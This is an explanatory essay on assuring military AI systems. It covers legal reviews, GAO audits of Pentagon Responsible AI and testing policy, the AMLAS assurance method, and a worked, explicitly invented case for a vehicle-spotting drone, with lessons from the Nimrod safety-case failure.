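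Article 36 also applies only to weapons, means and methods of warfare. *Australia's Approach to AI Governance in Security and Defence* (2021) lists military uses of AI that include distinguishing combatants from non-combatants, resupply vehicles, maintenance and personnel records. A program that schedules maintenance clearly falls outside Article 36. Software that ranks targets is harder to classify, since it can influence every attack without firing anything. The Protocol doesn't require states to publish their reviews, so outsiders seldom learn how states resolve such cases.

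Britain has a broader domestic rule. Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence issued in November 2024, covers AI throughout defence and not only in weapons, so it would apply to the corporal's unarmed drone. Teams have to assess risks throughout a system's life, and riskier projects need more senior approval. Each defence organisation also appoints a senior officer for responsible AI. The wide scope closes the gap left by the American directive, but the same staff have to consider everything from office software to targeting tools, so the rule's effectiveness depends largely on how well they separate serious cases from trivial ones.

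### What American auditors found

An October 2026 GAO report examined how well the Pentagon follows its own "Responsible AI" policy. The policy grew out of ethical principles adopted in 2020. Six tenets followed in 2021, including warfighter trust and requirements validation, and a 2022 plan divided the work into 64 lines of effort. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer issues the guidance, and the services and agencies carry it out.

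GAO surveyed officials on ten AI projects, six of which had identified operational risks. Officials on four projects said their requirements did not align with the tenets, and officials on three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after fielding. Three of ten oversight posts were filled.

The ten projects GAO reviewed are fewer than 3% of the 378 uses of AI the Pentagon reported in February 2026. If GAO had drawn them at random, three "don't know" answers in ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere from 7% to 65%. But GAO looked only at selected parts of the department, so the share across the whole department could fall outside that range. Some projects were also at an early stage, when officials can reasonably be unsure about monitoring that may be years away.

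The count of projects with identified risks is also ambiguous, because a project that has found operational risks may be better off than one that reports none, since its staff have at least looked. The missing plans for monitoring are more worrying. Monitoring shows a force when a new camouflage net or a change of season has made its test results obsolete, and engineers can build the necessary logging into a drone much more easily than they can add it to thousands of drones in the field.

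GAO recommended that the Chief Digital and AI Officer take three modest administrative steps: define roles in the forum for resolving Responsible AI issues, decide how often it meets, and address the staff shortage. Since August 2025 the officer has reported to the under secretary for research and engineering instead of directly to the deputy secretary of defense. This may bring the office closer to engineers, but it also puts a layer between the officer and the deputy secretary, who can settle disputes between services.

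GAO's December 2025 audit examined testing policy for all weapons, not just AI. It compared the Pentagon's rules with four practices of leading companies: involving testers early, testing in repeated rounds, using digital twins and threads, and gathering users' views throughout. A digital twin is a virtual copy of a product that engineers update to match the real one, and a digital thread links the records of the product's design, manufacture and use.

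The rules for software and urgent purchases reflected some of these practices, but the rules for major programmes and the faster "middle tier", which together account for most weapons spending, largely did not. Testing in repeated rounds matters even more for a learned function than for a new engine, because each round of retraining creates a version that needs its own evidence. A digital twin would help less with the drone's main function if, like many simulators, it reproduced flight well but enemy tanks badly.

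All 13 of GAO's recommendations were still open in March 2026. The Pentagon's research and engineering office planned to revise its test policies by the end of 2026, and the Army and Navy expected to need until the end of 2027. The Navy rejected one recommendation, which would have required written agreements on how testers obtain users' feedback. Instead, it planned to recommend that programme managers invite fleet representatives to their working groups. This is a weak substitute because managers could choose not to invite them, and those who most need unwelcome feedback may be the least likely to ask for it.

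### Fewer testers and tighter deadlines

Under the directive, the Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation sets standards for realistic tests of autonomous weapons and for collecting data after fielding, and evaluates whether the weapons that the office oversees have met the standard. But in May 2025 the defence secretary ordered the office to shrink and to keep only the functions that the law requires. The latest budget request proposed cutting the office's funding by two-thirds, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026).

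A directive is departmental policy, not law, so duties that exist only in the directive are hard to defend against such an order. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed a draft defence bill that would write the review process into law and make the test office responsible for ensuring that weapons perform as expected against adaptive enemies. The bill would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which could supply the kind of evidence that was missing for Patriot. The House committee's version was less specific, and Liang described the Senate text's path through Congress as uncertain. Giving the test office legal duties while removing most of its budget would achieve little.

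Policy on speeding up AI development has advanced more quickly. In January 2026 the defence secretary issued an AI strategy that calls for a wartime footing and an "AI first" force, and sets new deadlines for development. The strategy also changed the emphasis of Responsible AI, a term that GAO reports now includes using models free from suppliers' restrictions that could limit lawful military uses. Such restrictions are a real concern for commanders, but they don't affect whether a model can distinguish a tank from a tractor.

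Trump's June memorandum orders agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment and to assure that AI is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes it as a decisive shift in priority from cautious governance to adoption. The deadlines fit that reading. The weapons directive was due after 90 days, but standard methods for testing AI in national security were due for review only after 120, so the directive might have to be written without them.

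The planned Autonomous Warfare Command has the tightest schedule. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* that it is meant to address an acquisition system that isn't keeping pace with technology. Vincent describes a one-page memo of 30 November that sets dates for nominating a commander, creating career fields in robotics and discussing new purchasing powers with Congress. If Congress does not legislate, the defence secretary can delegate powers he already has.

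None of the milestones Vincent lists concerns testing, though a one-page memo leaves out a lot. The command should reach initial capability by October 2027, before the Army and Navy expect to finish revising their test policies. If it both buys uncrewed systems and is accountable for how many it fields, it will need independent testers more than most organisations do.

### Whether delay costs more than imperfection

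The official case for speed is that delay does more harm than fielding imperfect systems. A military that fields adequate equipment this year may defeat one that is still perfecting something better. Rules can also fall behind the systems they govern. Senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that a policy on AI could be outdated after six months.

Whether an independent trial is worth the delay depends partly on how likely the system is to have a serious fault that the trial would catch. Suppose an armed drone that works properly would save two lives a month, and the trial takes three months. Delaying a working drone would then lose six lives. If the drone has such a fault, fielding it untested would cause a net loss of 30 lives before anyone notices and withdraws it. If the probability of such a fault is p, the trial is worthwhile when 30p is greater than 6(1 − p), or when p is above 6/36, about 17%.

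If nobody monitors the drone in service and the fault goes unnoticed until 90 people have died because of it, the trial is worthwhile when the chance of a fault is above about 6%. If the trial would catch only half of such faults, that threshold rises to about 12%. Good monitoring therefore strengthens the case for fielding early. A force undermines its best argument for speed if it cuts its testers and also leaves project staff unsure whether anyone will monitor the system.

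The calculation leaves out some possible harms. In a letter to the defence secretary, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) argued that an incident involving friendly troops or civilians could lead allies to restrict American access to their bases or airspace, and that an enemy might provoke one by manipulating a hastily fielded system. He was particularly concerned that the Pentagon would shorten testing when it revised the directive. He wrote only a week after Trump's order, so his letter gives no evidence that the revision would do this. Still, losing access to an allied base could do far more harm than a few months' delay for trials.

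Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 directive as a Pentagon official and later co-wrote the study of West Point cadets, is less worried. He told NOTUS that he trusts the military to prioritise reliability in the weapons it deploys. Commanders have strong reasons to reject a weapon they see fail. Those reasons are weaker when the failure is rare, harms people outside the force or stays hidden, and Patriot shows that a service can tolerate a known fault for years. Horowitz himself wants Congress to write the central role of human judgement into law.

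In *Safe and Effective*, the think tank CNAS disputes the assumption that assurance mainly causes delay. It recommends putting operators alongside developers early, when design errors are cheapest to correct. It also wants contracts to require suppliers to disclose how they built a system and which parts use AI, so that testers don't encounter "hidden AI". For the drone, testers could then learn at the start of a trial, rather than from a crash, that a supplier had replaced the simple tracking program with a network.

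CNAS also asks policy offices and engineers to turn broad principles into measures that testers can use. Someone testing the drone's network can do little with the word "equitable", for instance, but could test a requirement that the network's false-alarm rate be no higher on ambulances and buses than on other vehicles. Programmes could define such measures while still collecting training images, adding little time.

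The Pentagon's 2022 plan rested on a similar idea, that trust in AI would overcome hesitation and so speed up its adoption. GAO likewise found that companies bring complex products to market quickly by testing them repeatedly during development. Their experience applies only partly to the military, because few companies face an opponent who studies their products to defeat them. It is still a good reason to test earlier and more often, but that requires testers, and the Pentagon has been cutting their numbers.

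## How the evidence can be combined into a case for use in theatre

An officer deciding whether to use the drone in theatre may receive its score on held-out images, a log of range flights, the results of an experiment with corporals and a hazard matrix. Each is evidence on a different question, and a good result in one can distract from a gap in another. Engineers combine the results in an assurance case so that a reader can see which claims have no support.

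### Building a case for a learned component

The Department of Defense recommends AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the method into six stages. Engineers work through these while they develop the machine-learning component, and go back a stage or two whenever they find a problem. The process produces 34 pieces of evidence, according to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies it to an emergency brake that detects pedestrians.

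Engineers draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard set of labelled boxes.

| Element | What it contains | Example for the drone |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A claim | The network finds at least 90% of vehicles in open farmland |
| Strategy | How the author splits a claim into smaller ones | Treat open ground and woodland separately |
| Solution | Evidence for a claim | Results of 400 flights over vehicles that testers had placed |
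| Context | Conditions in which the claim holds | Summer, daylight, six vehicle types |
| Assumption | Something the author takes as true | Enemy vehicles look like those in the trial |
| Justification | Why the author thinks a step is sound | The reason for stopping at 400 flights |

AMLAS provides an argument template for each stage, which engineers complete with the details of their own system. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) do this for a self-driving car's stop-sign detector in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*.

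In the first stage, scoping, they take the detector's safety requirements from a hazard analysis of the whole car. Once the car is within 80 metres of a stop sign, the detector must detect the sign in 95% of video frames. It must also report a sign that isn't there in fewer than 1% of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. Such requirements need precise wording because a detector can meet a 95% average in different ways. At 20 metres a second and 30 frames a second, the car's camera takes 120 frames over those 80 metres. The detector could average 95% by missing every sign in six of those frames, which is harmless, or by missing one sign in 20 in all 120 frames, in which case the car drives through the junction without stopping.

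In the second stage, engineers turn the requirements into quantities they can measure on a network. Paterson and colleagues require a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This common score combines recall, precision and how well the detector's boxes fit the objects. The detector must maintain that score across listed levels of rain, fog, glare, darkness, obstruction and damage to the sign. Because Hawkins and colleagues warn against relying too much on a single measure, and this one covers three requirements, the engineers have to show that 0.90 is enough to satisfy all three.

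The third stage covers the data, which should be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. In the example, the car will drive in Britain but the pictures come from Germany, so somebody has to remove pictures of signs that British roads don't have. Accurate labels can matter as much as the choice of network. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study in which a medical model's errors fell by 30% when three eye specialists settled disputed labels by adjudication instead of a majority vote.

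In stage four, developers train candidate networks, record the reason for each decision and choose one network. In stage five, separate testers try to make it fail using data the developers have never seen. These data need not be balanced, and should include more hard cases than the car would normally meet. In the stop-sign illustration, testers add artificial fog until the score drops below 0.90. This happens at 0.5 on their fog scale, a figure that is useful only if someone can relate it to real fog.

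In the last stage, engineers install the network on the hardware it will run on, repeat the tests there, and set up monitors to check their assumptions. They repeat this stage for every update.

AMLAS covers only the learned component. Its patterns contain an explicit assumption that engineers identified the right requirements for the whole system. For the drone, that system includes what the artillery does with the corporal's report. AMLAS also suits supervised learning best. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts it for reinforcement learning, to which the original does not directly apply, and Paterson and colleagues mostly leave out large language models. A case for an agent would have to start from the kind of narrow claims Richard and colleagues propose.

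### The drone's case

Suppose the army has finished testing version 7 of the drone's software. The results below are invented.

| Claim | Evidence | Doubt that remains | Restriction that covers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| In summer farmland by day, the network finds at least 90% of vehicles in the open | It found 372 of 400, one per flight | Testers used their own army's vehicles. Under trees it found only 52 of 100 | Use the boxes on open ground only. Scouts search the woods |
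| The tablet shows a warning when conditions leave the operating envelope | It did so on 57 of 60 flights over snow, smoke or fog | A new disguise may change too few pixels to trigger it | Switch the boxes off in snow, smoke or fog. Never report ground as clear because the screen is empty |
| Operators reject wrong boxes | Corporals rejected 980 of 1,000 false boxes and kept 95 of 100 true ones | The corporals were rested and nobody was shooting at them | Find a second source before artillery fires. Stop using the boxes above 60 an hour |
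| The drone comes home if the radio link fails | Traced and tested code; 300 flights with the link cut and no drone lost | Testers jammed radio and satellite navigation together only in simulation. An enemy may follow the drone | Land 500 metres from the company. Do not fly where satellite navigation is jammed |
| Every drone carries a version that testers approved | A check at start-up; each new version runs on 1,000 recorded vehicles and makes 50 flights | The recordings go out of date | No update without the test unit's signature |

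The result in the third row is weaker than it looks because, over farmland with few tanks, the network produces about 36 false boxes an hour and only three true ones. The corporals reject 98% of the false boxes, but that rate was measured on 1,000 of them, so the share they wrongly accept could be as high as 3%. At 3%, they would confirm 1.1 false boxes an hour and 2.9 true ones, so more than a quarter of the "tanks" they report could be tractors or shadows. The restriction on artillery is based on this calculation.

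A restriction on how a system is used works only if soldiers follow it. A corporal who has to walk 500 metres under fire to collect a drone will soon start landing it next to her trench, even if the rules forbid it. Testers should therefore record how often units break each rule during trials. If most units break a rule, the doubt it was meant to address remains.

### One page for a commander

Few company commanders will read a case with 34 pieces of evidence. The British Defence AI Centre's handbook includes templates for short "model cards", which cover a model's purpose, performance, risks and limits, and "system cards" for the system around it, as Whittaker, in *AI and Defence*, explains. Those mainly help project teams. A commander needs something closer to an order:

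| Vehicle-marking drone, version 7 | |
|---|---|
| Where it works | Open farmland, summer, daylight, six vehicle types |
| Where it does not | Woods, where it finds about half. Snow, smoke, fog and camouflage nets |
| What to expect | About 40 boxes an hour, of which three are right. In the open it misses up to one vehicle in ten |
| Rules | Send scouts into the woods. Get a second source before calling artillery. An empty screen does not mean clear ground |
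| Signs of failure | Five of the last 20 vehicles reported by other units had no box. More than 60 boxes an hour. A conditions warning that lasts over a minute |
| If you see one | Switch off the boxes, keep the video and tell the test unit |
| Expires | 31 August. Earlier if the software changes, the unit moves theatre or the enemy changes its camouflage |
| Who may extend it | The brigade commander and the head of the test unit, jointly |
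| Who accepted the risk | Name, rank and date |

The brigade commander and the tester must both sign an extension, because the commander knows how badly soldiers need the drone and the tester knows whether the evidence still applies. The manufacturer and the programme manager have no vote because both would find it awkward to withdraw the product. In an emergency, a commander may still break the rules on the card, but should record it so that nobody later counts it as approved use.

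### Keeping the approval narrow

The card approves one task. The Department of Defense calls this task-based certification and compares it with the way people earn qualifications step by step. The drone might first qualify to mark vehicles in the open, later to do so under trees, and perhaps one day to cue artillery without a second source. Each task has its own tests, and testers can withhold one certificate without grounding the drone. The Department concedes that judging complex tasks is partly subjective. Separate certificates also don't guarantee that the drone can do the tasks together. For example, dodging enemy fire may shake its camera too much for it to mark vehicles at the same time.

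Fielding a system in stages limits how many people a hidden fault can harm. Dstl points out that exposure to a risk grows with the number of systems and the time they are in use. Suppose a fault causes one mistaken strike in 10,000 flights. A trial of 300 flights would probably miss it. Four drones that each fly twice a day for a month make 240 flights, which gives about a 2.4% chance of a mistaken strike. Two thousand drones flying at the same rate make 120,000 flights in that month and would cause about 12 mistaken strikes.

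A cautious first stage is a "shadow deployment", Hawkins and colleagues' term for running the new system in the real environment while a proven one does the work. The drone could fly with its boxes hidden from the company while scouts search as before. Next, a few companies could use the boxes, and then a brigade. The army should decide beforehand which results would move the drone up a stage and which would move it back down, because otherwise approvals will tend only to widen.

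For drift, Paterson and colleagues distinguish online monitoring, which checks a component against its requirements during use, from offline monitoring, which looks for changes that make the requirements themselves unsuitable. They mention a system for diagnosing prostate cancer that could correctly report cancer in a sample but mark too little of the diseased tissue. Nobody had identified this hazard during design, and discovering it led the team to reconsider the original hazard analysis.

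The card's rule about 20 vehicles is a simple online monitor, triggered when the network misses five or more of them. If the network still detects 93% of vehicles, as in the trial, the rule gives a false alarm only about 1% of the time. The rule catches a fall in the detection rate to 52% with 99% probability, but a fall to 80% with only 37% probability. Detecting smaller declines reliably therefore requires more sightings, which the test unit can get by pooling reports from several companies.

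When a monitor trips, engineers have to work out which evidence is no longer valid. In the framework of Abeywickrama and colleagues, they attach a monitor or a minimum confidence, such as 0.95, to individual claims. A claim reopens if its monitor trips or confidence falls below the minimum. The team then sorts claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, and replaces the missing evidence in an order based on its cost and how critical each claim is to safety. So far the researchers have built only the part that operates during design. For the drone, a new camouflage net would reopen the claim about accuracy but not the one about lost links. A new radio would mainly affect the claim about lost links.

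A fixed review date is still useful as a backstop, because monitors miss some problems. The date should reflect how quickly the enemy can adapt. Russian jamming ruined the accuracy of Excalibur shells within six weeks, so a six-month approval for such a weapon would have been worthless for most of its term. The approval should lapse on the review date unless somebody renews it, because a busy headquarters will not get round to cancelling it.

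Rollback means returning to an earlier version when a new one performs badly. It is easiest if engineers keep the network separate from the software that flies the drone, a practice the Department of Defense calls code isolation. They can then swap networks without repeating every flight-safety test. Before anyone relies on the old network, engineers need to test that it still works with the tablet and the camera. The evidence for the old network may also have expired. If the army retrained the network because the enemy had adopted new nets, going back to version 6 restores a network that cannot detect objects through them. Sometimes the only safe fallback is to fly the drone with the boxes switched off.

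### Comparing the drone with the alternative

A commander who decides against using the drone still has to find the tanks another way. Hawkins and colleagues list existing systems as one source of criteria for acceptable risk, along with standards and the views of experts. In an example they take from eye medicine, a model classed 13 urgent cases as routine, while one of eight specialists did so 20 times. They note that human performance may vary too much for a single comparison.

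For the company, the alternative is scouts on foot. Suppose it meets ten enemy vehicles a month in open country, and each one it fails to notice leads to two casualties on average. The scouts miss one vehicle in eight and suffer one casualty a month on patrol. A cautious commander assumes the drone will perform at the pessimistic end of the trial results, where it misses one vehicle in ten and a quarter of artillery requests are aimed at something harmless. With scouts, one request in 20 is wrong. The company makes ten requests a month, and a mistaken strike kills or injures 0.4 civilians on average.

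| Casualties a month, open ground | Scouts on foot | Drone | Drone, with a second source before artillery fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers on patrol | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rest of the company | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Civilians | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Total | 3.7 | 3.0 | 2.5 |

(Waiting for a second source lets some tanks fire first, which accounts for the extra 0.3.)

The drone has a better total than the scouts even without the second source, but partly because it moves harm from soldiers to farmers. Unlike the farmers, the soldiers on patrol have training, body armour and some say in how their unit operates, and they benefit directly from the drone. An approval should therefore give a separate figure for each group, and an officer who accepts a higher figure for one group should have to explain why. The people at risk can also be friendly forces, like the aircrew whom Patriot batteries shot down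 in 2003.

Under trees, the scouts do better than the drone. They miss a quarter of the vehicles there, which, together with the patrol losses, results in six friendly casualties a month. The drone could miss 57% of the vehicles, which would result in 11.4 casualties a month.

Two casualties per missed vehicle is a guess, but the conclusion depends on it less than the numbers in the table do. In the open, the company loses fewer soldiers with the drone than with the scouts, whatever the figure. Under trees, it loses more with the drone unless a missed vehicle causes fewer than about 0.3 casualties. Armies rarely test their existing methods as hard as their new equipment, and the weakest figure here is probably the scouts' error rate in woods, which comes from only 20 vehicles.

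Now suppose that enemy drones start to hunt patrols in the woods, and patrol losses rise from one casualty a month to seven. The scouts' total becomes 12, slightly more than the drone's 11.4. A commander could then reasonably use the drone under trees. The urgency has changed how much risk is worth accepting, but the evidence is the same as before, and the network still found only 52 of 100 vehicles there.

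The record should separate the decision to accept a risk from the evidence that the system works. The Department of Defense advises programmes to document their tolerance for risk before deployment. An emergency approval to fly a drone over woodland might read, "Accepted at 57% missed, because of patrol losses, until 15 July." Without the reason and the date, a staff officer renewing the paperwork in September may see only that the drone has flown over woods all summer and conclude that it works there.

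### When the decision comes first

The main objection to assurance cases is that people write them to justify decisions they have already made. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, when leaking fuel reached a hot pipe. All 14 people on board died. In *The Nimrod Review*, Haddon-Cave (2009) called the aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish".

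The Nimrod safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to passages from the review in *Normalisation of Deviance* (London Review of Books). The people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. Haddon-Cave (2017) said in a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, that 40% of the risks, including the fatal one, had not been properly closed or mitigated. The air base that flew the aircraft had no part in writing the case, and few people there knew it existed. Fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s had caused no alarm.

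Haddon-Cave listed a dozen faults in military safety cases generally, including excessive length, equal attention to trivial and deadly hazards, and audits that checked the process but ignored the substance. The one most relevant to AMLAS is that authors set out to argue that equipment is safe instead of asking what might make it unsafe. He warned specifically about Goal Structuring Notation, because the box at the top already contains the desired answer. He had seen diagrams yards long and thought their complexity gave false comfort.

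A learned function makes this drift easier. A team can test the drone in 20 kinds of terrain and then draw the operating envelope around the ones where it did well. The team can also adjust the alert threshold after seeing the results. Every number in the finished case would still be true. To prevent such adjustments, the army would have to set the claims, the envelope and the pass marks before the trial, and report every condition it tested.

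Haddon-Cave called safety cases invaluable when used properly, but he wanted them short, written in-house with a major role for front-line operators and maintainers, and renamed "Risk Cases". Two York specialists he cites suggested arguing that the risks are under control instead of claiming that the system is safe.

Independent challenge is the usual remedy, but formal independence is evidently not enough, since the Nimrod already had an independent adviser, the company QinetiQ. A useful challenger needs the skill to find flaws in the argument, access to the raw results, and a career that does not depend on the conclusion. The team challenging the drone's case should include a corporal who has flown it in the rain, since she will know about faults that were never reported.

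Recording counter-evidence would make a one-sided case easier to spot. The Department of Defense tells authors to document "defeaters", or reasons a claim might be false. One defeater for the drone is that testers used their own army's vehicles. The authors can address it with new evidence or a restriction. If they can do neither, it remains unresolved and should be listed on the commander's card.

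Stating the confidence in each claim separately lets readers see which results are weak and how doubts accumulate. If a case contains five limits, each at 95% confidence, the chance that at least one is too optimistic can be as high as 25%. To be 95% confident in all five together, the army would need 99% confidence in each, which raises the number of failure-free flights needed to show a failure rate below 1% from 299 to 459. Some claims rest on judgement and can't honestly be given a percentage. For those, a sentence about what would change the author's mind is more informative than an invented figure.

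There is little evidence that these remedies work. The best example in the Department's guidebook is a 2023 case study of an uncrewed aircraft flown by a neural network. After the aircraft's mandatory airworthiness and safety reviews, a team of experts examined how each command could cause harm if it were missing, wrong, badly timed or too long. They found another 50 safety-critical issues, including unclear handovers between the human and the software, and the test procedures changed in 49 places. This shows that looking for hazards can reveal some that an approval process missed. But the study had no comparison group, and nobody knows how many of the 50 issues would have led to an accident.

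Sujan et al. (2016) cite studies suggesting a lack of evidence that safety cases are effective as a tool for regulators. Criticism alone has not fixed the faults in safety cases. Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash heard many of the same complaints, about consultants, bureaucracy and shallow audits, and its reports began to appear in 2001, the year work on the Nimrod case started. Teams have applied AMLAS to wildfire alerts and sepsis treatment as well as emergency braking. These projects suggest that engineers can follow the method, but Paterson and colleagues are still evaluating how well it works.

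An army could test the remedies with a small experiment. It could take a finished case, plant ten serious flaws in it, and give it to two groups of reviewers, one of which has to write down reasons for rejecting the system before reading the argument. The army would learn more about the value of recorded counter-evidence by comparing how many flaws each group finds than from another set of guidelines.
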